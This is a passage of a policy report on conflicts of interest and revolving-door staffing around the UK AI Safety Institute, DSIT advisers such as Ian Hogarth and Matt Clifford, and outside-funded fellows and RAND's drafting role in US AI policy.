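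Two DSIT officials moved to Anthropic in 2025 under very different conditions. The department approved both moves, and neither official's job title mentioned the institute. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined the company's external affairs staff 18 days after leaving. DSIT told her not to engage with the UK government for three months and banned her for a year from lobbying for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. She could still work on the company's cooperation agreement with the government. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, joined Anthropic's technical staff the day after he left. He had to keep privileged information to himself, but had no waiting period or specific lobbying ban.

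The difference makes sense if the main danger is lobbying, since engineers do little of it. With a model tester, the danger is that the developer could learn what the government looks for, which tests it finds hardest to run, and perhaps where its methods are weak. A promise of confidentiality formally covers most of this, but it is hard to check whether a researcher has used what she knows when designing a company's next model.

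Departments publish their decisions only for senior grades. No job title in DSIT's lists for 2025 or its list for early 2026 (DSIT, 2026) mentions the institute, but most testers could have gone to a developer without appearing in the lists. Oversight of junior cases has also been thin. The Civil Service Commission did not begin its first audit of how departments handle applications below director-general level until April 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*).

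The list of staff in the rules includes civil servants seconded to other organisations but does not mention people seconded to the government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consulting firm, hired a senior official from elsewhere in DSIT who led the government's AI programme, then seconded the official back to the same job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole. It also found that Faculty, one of the Taskforce's 11 partners, had placed an employee in the department.

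### Where the early staff went

Huang is the clearest case of an early recruit who later joined an AI developer. She worked at DeepMind before her time in government. She is now a research scientist on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and still advises the Collective Intelligence Project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. Her biography does not give the date she joined Anthropic, and nothing in it suggests that she broke any rule.

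Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. He went on to do doctoral research at Cambridge, hold a visiting fellowship at Oxford and, as a vice-chair, help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

Leung stayed much longer. She became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, and from August 2025 she split her time between that job and a new one as the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would become the institute's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's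 Hoover Institution.

Irving rose to chief scientist and still held that title after Leung became the prime minister's adviser, so he stayed at least 18 months. He has since co-founded Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to align superintelligent AI, which he discussed on a podcast from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The host, Tom Reed, had worked at the institute on testing models before release, and then at the think tank GovAI.

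The people who came from AI laboratories stayed in government longer than some of those with lighter ties. Leung was on the institute's staff for almost three years, though for roughly the last year she was also advising the prime minister. Krueger stayed for about six months and Chowdhury for less than four. These are only a few prominent people, and a junior engineer with a company offer may behave quite differently, but their tenures count against the idea that laboratory staff stayed only briefly.

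Departures could still disrupt the institute's work. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in the summer of 2026, weeks before Leung stepped back, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Written methods and shared software help a team continue its work after such departures. The institute had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in May 2024, so at least that software remained available when the people who wrote it left.

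### Whether to hire from AI laboratories

The main reason to hire from laboratories was skill, since few people outside the companies had worked on the largest models. Someone who has trained a model to refuse harmful requests has a good idea of how those refusals fail. Well-known recruits also attract others. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the Taskforce would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later Irving had joined the institute, which was using his name to advertise vacancies.

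Critics point to what companies gain when government staff leave to join them. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued in 2026 that officials who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports his comments, which were about a more senior appointee, but the argument applies at least as well to people who know how the government tests models. Former laboratory staff may also bring the industry's assumptions into government.

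The government was right to hire from laboratories in 2023, because otherwise it would have had to rely even more on the companies' own tests. It handled departures less well. It worked hard to hire researchers within weeks but did not publish where most of them went next, though it could have published a yearly count of moves to AI developers without exposing anyone's private affairs.

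## Appointing advisers and leaders with industry ties

The UK Taskforce's leaders raised more concern over what they already owned or ran when they arrived than over what they might do after leaving, which the business appointment rules govern. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had invested in companies whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of its advisory board, was a venture capitalist with stakes in dozens of companies. Another board member, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had co-founded the organisation that ARC Evals belonged to.

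DSIT accepted these ties and tried to limit their effects, mainly by having people declare their interests, sell some holdings and stand aside from certain decisions.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. When the UK government announced his appointment in June 2023, it added a note that he had agreed to steps to manage potential conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) or safety tools for them. The note did not include the companies' names or a deadline for the sales.

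Hogarth's agreement with DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, applied from 14 June 2023. DSIT published the details in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, about 16 months after he started.

The process began with sorting his investments by whether they related directly to the Taskforce's work. DSIT counted four as in scope, and Hogarth agreed to give those up. He also sold a fifth that he could have kept:

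| Company | What it does | In scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Builds the Claude models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | AI safety start-up in London | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Makes security tools for language models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Builds image and language models | Yes | Kept a shareholding, but arranged to make no personal gain from it |
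| Faculty | British AI company | No | Sold his shares anyway |

DSIT does not explain why Hogarth kept the Stability AI shares, who would receive any profit from them or when he made the arrangement. The timing matters because Hogarth gave evidence to the Lords alongside Ben Brooks of Stability AI in September 2023, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The public could not know at the time whether Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, still stood to gain from Stability AI.

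Under the agreement, Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if they were worth more by the time he found a buyer. In a hypothetical case, a chair owns 1,000 shares worth £100 each on the day he starts and sells them six months later, when they are worth £250 each. An ordinary sale would bring him £250,000, but under this rule he gets £100,000 and the buyer gets the other £150,000 of value. The chair therefore gains nothing by helping the company while he waits to sell, and nobody has to work out whether his decisions caused the rise.

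This worked well for private companies, whose shares can take months to sell. It also cost Hogarth money if the shares rose, and Anthropic's value has multiplied since 2023. But the buyer would get that gain, so a chair who sold to a friend or business partner would be making them a large gift, and DSIT does not name the buyers. It also does not explain what would have happened if the price had fallen. If the share in the invented example had dropped to £60, nobody would willingly have paid £100 for it.

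Hogarth also agreed to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. Procurement is only a small part of a testing body's work, and the published terms would not have kept him out of decisions such as which company's model to test first or how to describe a bad result. This gap mattered little once he had sold his shares, but the register gives no dates for the sales. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, DSIT was still putting the measures in place, so Hogarth may have owned Anthropic shares while his team was negotiating access to Anthropic's models. The price rule removed much of this risk, because he could not have profited from a rise in the shares' price during that period.

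DSIT defined the Taskforce's scope narrowly. Faculty became one of the Taskforce's partners, yet DSIT classed Hogarth's stake in the company as outside the Taskforce's work. The definition covered companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, but not automatically those that might work for the Taskforce. Hogarth was right to sell his stake, and the rules should have required him to.

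The last main condition barred Hogarth from sharing non-public information from his government role with his outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, where he agreed to stand aside from decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He could still have an indirect interest in such a company if he was only a minority, passive investor in a fund. The ban on sharing information is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because even if Hogarth kept documents from his partners, what he had learned about which kinds of AI product work would still inform his everyday judgement as an investor.

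Together, the financial rules removed most of what Hogarth could have gained personally from favouring the companies he was overseeing, and nobody has produced evidence that he did favour them. The public could not see these rules while he was building the Taskforce.

### What the Lords committee asked for

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote to DSIT on 22 September 2023 asking how it was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. The permanent secretary, Sarah Munby (2023), replied four weeks later that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail. She and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures for managing the conflicts, but she declined to publish it because she considered it commercially sensitive. She offered to meet Stowell instead.

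DSIT had a reasonable case for some secrecy at that point. Buyers who know that someone has to sell can hold out for a lower price, and companies may not want their share values made public. But that case weakens once the sale is complete, and DSIT could have named the four companies without giving the value of the stakes, as it eventually did.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. It published its conclusions in February 2024, in Chapter 3 of *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee was reassured by how seriously the government treated the matter, and it praised Hogarth for accepting a financial loss and extra scrutiny. It also said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy.

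The committee criticised DSIT for publishing too little about its measures for managing conflicts of interest and for setting no deadline to confirm publicly that they were complete. It considered some conflicts inevitable when governments appoint experts from the private sector, so it thought the public needed to see how officials were dealing with them. It argued that even an unfounded perception of a conflict could damage confidence in the government's AI work. Openness would also protect appointees, it added, because they could then answer questions about their finances directly.

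It recommended that for high-profile AI roles the government should:

- publish more high-level information about the types of measures it was arranging;
- confirm publicly, within six months of the appointment, that the measures were complete.

This request was modest, since it would not have required Hogarth to publish his bank statements or name every company. If the rule had applied to him, DSIT would have had to publish a statement by mid-December 2023, and either finish the sales by then or say that it had not.

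The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), sent the government's response in April, and the committee published it on 2 May. She agreed on the importance of guarding against conflicts of interest. She wrote that everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, which DSIT then handled through a process the permanent secretary had agreed. She did not mention the six-month statement, and her answer concerned researchers, although the committee had asked about people in high-profile roles.

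Stowell was disappointed and replied that protection against regulatory capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Donelan (2024) answered in a second letter, on 16 May, that the government had brought in technical expertise "without compromising our impartiality". She also repeated DSIT's point that the institute was not a regulator. This did not answer the complaint, because the institute's results could still help or embarrass a company, and Donelan expected them to inform the government's approach to regulation.

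A member of the public had more success than the committee. On 12 September 2024, they made a freedom of information request for the interests declared by Matt Clifford and by Saul Klein, another Faculty shareholder with a public role. DSIT issued its *Response* (2024) on 10 October and published Clifford's declaration online the same day, citing the wider public interest. It published Hogarth's eight days later. DSIT did not say that the request had led it to publish Hogarth's too, but the timing suggests it did.

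The Hogarth register gave more information than the committee had asked for, including the names of the companies and an explanation of the price rule. DSIT had a good agreement and would have gained from publishing it earlier. Because it waited, Hogarth faced questions for more than a year without the document that contained most of the answers.

### Matt Clifford's shares

Clifford held several government roles at once. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money, since July 2022. From August to November 2023 he was also the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, and in September the Taskforce named him vice-chair of its advisory board. He later wrote the government's plan for using AI to help the economy, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

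*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, lists 40 direct investments, including Faculty, which he had sold by the February 2025 version. The others included Helsing, a German military AI company, and the San Francisco Compute Company. Clifford was also co-founder and chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies. He declared that a relative had been a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, and had been seconded to DSIT.

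The published conditions apply to his 2025 role as AI opportunities adviser. They define the relevant companies far more broadly than Hogarth's agreement did, taking in those that use AI, train models, make safety tools, teach digital skills or supply computing power. But Clifford did not have to sell most of his holdings. Instead, DSIT largely froze them:

- He could make no new investments in companies within the scope.
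- He could not change the size of his existing holdings without the permanent secretary's written consent.
- He had to stand aside from all decisions about public procurement.
- He had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after the appointment ended, unless the permanent secretary released him earlier.

The exception was Faculty. Clifford agreed to make reasonable efforts to sell his stake as soon as he could, and to work out another solution with DSIT if he had not sold it within six months. He could charge no more than the price on the day he signed. This wording improved on that in Hogarth's register because it let Clifford sell at a lower price, and bear the loss himself, if the shares fell.

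A freeze stops an adviser from trading on what he learns, but it leaves him with a financial interest in the result. Clifford's job was to help AI spread through the British economy, and many of the companies he had invested in would do better if he succeeded. The government could reasonably reply that much of the country would benefit too, and that selling 40 small stakes in private companies would have taken a long time. The freeze was still a weaker protection than Hogarth's, and DSIT applied it to Clifford, who had more investments.

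The register also contains no separate conditions for Clifford's earlier seat on the institute's advisory board. Faculty became a Taskforce partner in October 2023, while he was vice-chair. The person who made the freedom of information request still described him as a shareholder in September 2024, and DSIT did not dispute this. He therefore seems to have owned part of a partner company for about a year while advising the body that worked with it. Nobody has shown that he influenced the partnership, and he may have stood aside from any discussion of it, but the public record does not show whether he did.

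Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* alleges that the register omitted other interests, including a role with an AI investment fund at the corporate advisory firm Hakluyt and some AI interests held through Entrepreneur First. DSIT replied that Clifford had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and that it had made arrangements to deal with possible conflicts, but it did not explain why these interests were missing from the public register. If DSIT's reply is right, Clifford did what the rules required and the department published an incomplete list, though the register would have misled readers either way.

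### Clifford's move to Anthropic

In September 2026 Clifford took a full-time job at Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, and officials had already agreed to this. The dates come mainly from a letter by the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026):

- 31 July: officials learned that Clifford meant to join Anthropic.
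- August: they agreed measures under which he could stay at ARIA, including standing aside from decisions that could benefit the company.
- 2 September: his new job became public.
- 4 September: Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to object.
- 6 September: Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, and he announced it the next day.

Onwurah called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), noting that much of ARIA's research involves AI. The Next Web reported that ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic and held a commercial licence with the company, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them.

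Clifford said he was leaving so that his new role would not become "a distraction from Aria’s incredible work", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes concerns about the new job but no misconduct.

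Officials had spent August designing an arrangement that lasted four days after it became public. They had reviewed the chair's conflict of interest before he started and put limits on it, but they assumed he could deal with it by leaving individual decisions to others. Onwurah objected to his holding both jobs at all. A chair sets an agency's priorities and represents it to ministers, and he cannot easily do that while a company with an interest in those priorities is paying him. Hogarth's price rule would not have helped, because it can neutralise the conflict from an old investment but not from a current salary.

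The government asked Clifford to remain as ARIA's chair until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and it tightened the conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that period. Clifford had to stay out of any discussion that might influence the wider AI sector and give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying these measures. At a research funder that does a lot of AI work, such restrictions could exclude the chair from much of the job, which is a good reason to keep the arrangement short.

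Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald gave no example of one, but he expressed confidence in the measures and told officials to review how the department manages conflicts. But his letter set out the main terms within three weeks of the public announcement. Some other appointments now also come with an early explanation. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* states that an appointee to the government's AI investment unit stands aside from decisions that affect her interests, under measures agreed with the permanent secretary.

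### Paul Christiano's two governments

Christiano had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models act as people intend. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced him as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner in the same September 2023 report. The Taskforce described him as a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center but did not mention that ARC Evals was the centre's evaluation team, or say whether he would stand aside when the board discussed the team's work.

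Christiano had no shares in ARC to sell, because it was a nonprofit, but he had an interest in its success. If the British government adopted ARC Evals' methods, the team would gain influence and probably find it easier to raise money. The natural safeguard was for Christiano to leave the room when ARC Evals came up, and the Taskforce could easily have announced that he would. The overlap shrank that December, when ARC Evals separated from ARC.

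He also had a tie to the AI company Anthropic, which in September 2023 named him one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose some of the company's directors. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, was another of the first trustees. A trustee has a duty to help the company pursue its stated mission, but a government adviser may have to recommend tests that the company would rather avoid. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so selling shares could not fix this conflict either.

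In the United States, the argument over Paul Christiano was about his beliefs. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over his expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute. According to its sources, they feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had chosen him. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders could not tell how many people objected or how senior they were.

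In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department defended the choice by citing his qualifications. At OpenAI he had helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. His new job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. Few people were better prepared, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, had already run tests of this kind.

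This shows that he was qualified, but the reported objection was that he would steer the institute towards the dangers he already worried about most. Belonging to a movement is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and it would be much worse for a government to screen scientists for their philosophical views than to hire a man with strong opinions. The better protection is to make sure that no one person's opinions decide the whole programme.

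### Outlook and the advisory board

The UK advisory board could have provided some of that protection. Its first seven members were:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford | Venture capitalist and chair of ARIA |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
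| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security; former venture capitalist |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

This group was strong at judging whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but weaker on discrimination or consumer harm. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks, and said more members would follow. In its account of the first year, AISI described the board as "National Security, technical and other specialists".

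The senior appointees also had ties to one another. Clifford's register lists Plural, Hogarth's fund, among the private funds he had invested in. Both men also had interests in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. These links break no rule and are unsurprising in a country with a small technology sector. But a vice-chair with money in the chair's fund may be less likely to challenge him, and the divestment rules were designed for companies that the institute might test.

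DSIT also wrote in Clifford's 2025 terms that it did not expect a conflict between his work as AI opportunities adviser and his position as vice-chair at the safety institute. The two roles may not have conflicted financially, but they required different instincts, because someone who wants businesses to adopt AI quickly has a reason to hope that the tests find nothing alarming.

The Lords committee had proposed ways to address this kind of problem. It worried that officials with little technical knowledge would depend on a small pool of private experts and slide into groupthink, and it separately thought that AI policy had become too narrowly focused on safety. It suggested that the government have people argue systematically against policies before adopting them, bring in outside critics, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. It also wanted officials to get more technical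 training so that they could judge the advice they received.

In her replies, Donelan promised a diverse range of experts and pointed to the institute's work with academics, ethicists and civil society groups. That might have widened the range of views, but she did not commit to formal challenge. No published condition in Hogarth's or Clifford's register covered their outlook. DSIT could tell Hogarth to sell his Anthropic shares at an old price, but it had no comparable rule for checking whether he and his advisers all had the same worries.

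## Accepting staff and policy drafts paid for by outside funders in Washington

The dispute in Washington was about money as well as outlook. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Senate offices and federal agencies. It also gave millions of dollars to RAND, a research institute whose staff helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Critics thought this gave a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic influence over the rules for both companies. There is good evidence of the funding, placements and drafting, but much less evidence that they changed what the government did.

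### How an IPA assignment works

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), a federal agency can borrow an employee from a state or local government, a university or certain nonprofits. The agency, the home employer and the employee sign a written agreement. The loan can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says in its guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, that the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. Taken literally, this advice means a nonprofit should pay someone's whole salary in a federal office only if it gains more from the loan than the government does.

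Either side can end the assignment at any time, so a home employer that disliked what its assignee was doing could call her back. The assignment also ends automatically if she stops working for that employer.

AI companies cannot lend staff this way, so OpenAI could not have lent an engineer to NIST. The regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), allows a nonprofit to do so only if one of its main functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to governments or universities. A qualifying nonprofit could hire someone who had just left OpenAI and lend that person to NIST after 90 days. The agency certifies the nonprofit using documents such as its bylaws and proof of its tax status, but the regulation does not require a list of donors.

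Federal ethics law applies to most of what a borrowed employee does. Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, set out the rules in a memo to agency ethics officials, Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*. These are the main ones:

- **Financial conflicts.** Borrowed staff may not take a substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their home employer's, unless the agency grants a waiver. A university researcher who supervises a federal project cannot recommend her own university for more of the work.
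- **Outside pay.** It is normally a crime for an executive branch official to take a salary from anyone else for government work. Justice Department lawyers informally advised that home employers may still pay borrowed staff, because the IPA expressly allows it.
- **Disclosure.** Only people in certain designated posts have to publish their finances. Someone with a set of one-off duties usually does not, though the agency may require a confidential report.
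- **Later work.** A former assignee can never represent someone else before the government on a specific case, such as a contract or grant, in which she took a substantial part.

The financial conflict rule that Cusick describes covers an adviser's home employer but not its funders. Suppose an adviser comes from a nonprofit that depends on a foundation, and the foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company. The rule would bar her from a decision about a grant to the nonprofit but would not, by itself, bar her from one about the AI company. Her agency could still ask her to stand aside under its general standards of conduct, but it would first have to know about the donor.

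### The different rules in Congress

Most of the attention in 2023 went to people working in Congress. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) says that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. This is probably wrong about Capitol Hill. The regulation's definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and OPM can add "similar agencies", but the definition does not mention congressional committees or members' offices.

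In Congress, the House and Senate each set their own rules for fellows. House members may not use private money to supplement their office budgets, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), but their offices may accept the temporary services of a fellow on a mid-career education programme. The committee does not consider fellows to be House employees if the House does not pay them, but it recommends that each office require them to follow House rules.

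The criminal law on financial conflicts that applies to IPA assignees covers the executive branch, not Congress. A fellow in a senator's office can therefore do similar work on AI policy with fewer legal restrictions, and the senator is largely responsible for noticing a conflict.

### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds for policy work. It then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Most of its early fellows came from AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

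On 13 October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. As Lazzaro recounts, they worked in:

- the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation;
- the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI;
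- the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both help write AI rules;
- the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State;
- influential think tanks.

Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. None of these fellows was placed at NIST, so they could influence AI laws, including laws on testing, but did not run the government's tests.

One well-placed fellow could easily matter more than several lobbyists. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, while a fellow already works in the office and may be the only person there who understands how a language model works. Even a dozen fellows could therefore matter alongside the tech industry's ordinary lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent almost $69 million at the federal level in 2022.

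OpenAI and Anthropic did not pay the fellows, but both had links to the fellows' funder. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The Anthropic investment raises the more obvious concern, because Moskovitz stood to profit if the company did well.

Many of the people Politico interviewed called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the network around Open Philanthropy would push Congress to focus on long-term dangers rather than on rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit AI systems, argued that a licensing system would entrench the existing leaders because only some companies would be able to cope with it. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New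 American, quotes her alongside the foundation's reply.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's team had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon says its purpose is to supply public servants who understand new technology, and Congress needed such people in 2023.

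Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy hand-picked advisers for senators, and if Levine was right, it did not. But his reply does not address Horizon's dependence on the foundation. A young organisation that owes its start to one donor has a reason to recruit people the donor would approve of, even if the donor never sees a list of candidates.

Raji's argument is economically plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over far more revenue than a start-up can. But the likely effects of licensing are weak evidence of why anyone supported it, since people who sincerely expect AI to cause a catastrophe would also want licences. Blumenthal has not been lenient with OpenAI, judging by his letter to the company about the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

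I think the larger problem was that so many of the voices had the same funder.

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million by October 2023 on preventing harm from future AI models. It had funded the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first lobbyist, and the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank. A senator might hear similar advice from a fellow, a think tank and a lobbyist backed by the same funder, and mistake it for three independent opinions. Open Philanthropy published its grants, but the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, another new group that Matsakis describes, had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

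### RAND's part in the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and worked in the Biden White House. The foundation wrote that it was impressed by this record.

| Gift | Amount | What Matheny chose to fund |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
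| 2023, for biosecurity | $14 million | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training for people in the field |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a research fund |

The April date comes from *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the last gift.

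Published totals for these gifts vary. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) gives more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity, which fits early reports of a $10 million biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy later listed that gift at $14 million. Senator Ted Cruz cited $16 million, which matches the April and October gifts without the biosecurity money. The three gifts total $30 million.

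A few days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it, according to a letter from Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That December, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the order's main rules on reporting and testing.

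Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results and their current and planned work to the government. It also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report it, and directed NIST to write testing guidelines. People on RAND's payroll therefore helped write the instructions that started the US government's testing work.

RAND described its part more modestly. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND does research on important subjects and shares it with policymakers. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson also said that the institute had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. That statement and Politico's account could both be true, because a recommendation can take the form of draft legal text that officials then rewrite. DailyAI wrote that RAND had helped draft the final documents, which goes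 further than Politico's findings as Cruz quotes them.

Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap makes it more likely that RAND influenced the text, though White House staff may have already wanted the same things. RAND could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its drafts for comparison with the order.

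Matheny's position at Anthropic made RAND's role more awkward. He sat with Paul Christiano on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was due to choose a majority of its directors within four years, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Matheny therefore had a say in who ran Anthropic while RAND, which he headed, was helping to write reporting requirements for AI developers, though he had no financial stake in the company. Tasha McCauley, who held a part-time research post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

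Matheny left the trust in December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a statement from Anthropic that he wanted to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. This was a good reason to leave, but it had also applied in October, when RAND was helping with the order.

None of this shows that RAND wrote the order to suit Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies built the kind of model that the reporting rules covered, so they had to do more paperwork. Cruz argued that the rules would protect established companies by discouraging new ones. That might have happened as smaller developers grew, but the order required companies to report on their models, not to get a licence to build them.

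### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation to ask about borrowed staff. He gave them two weeks to answer. The committee announced the inquiry in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

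Cruz was suspicious because the White House had announced in April that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days of the executive order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he suggested that IPA assignees might have done the work. He did not say how many there were, and the letter also mentions more routine explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing staff extra duties.

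Cruz asked the department to identify everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with their job titles, their work on AI and their written agreements. The request should have been easy to answer, since agencies must keep a copy of every IPA agreement. He added that the department had not responded when committee staff raised the subject earlier.

He was right that the programme lacked transparency. Agencies do not routinely send their agreements to OPM, although OPM can ask for reports. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the IPA, as Axios' *Scoop* noted. The public therefore has little chance of finding out who pays for the assignments.

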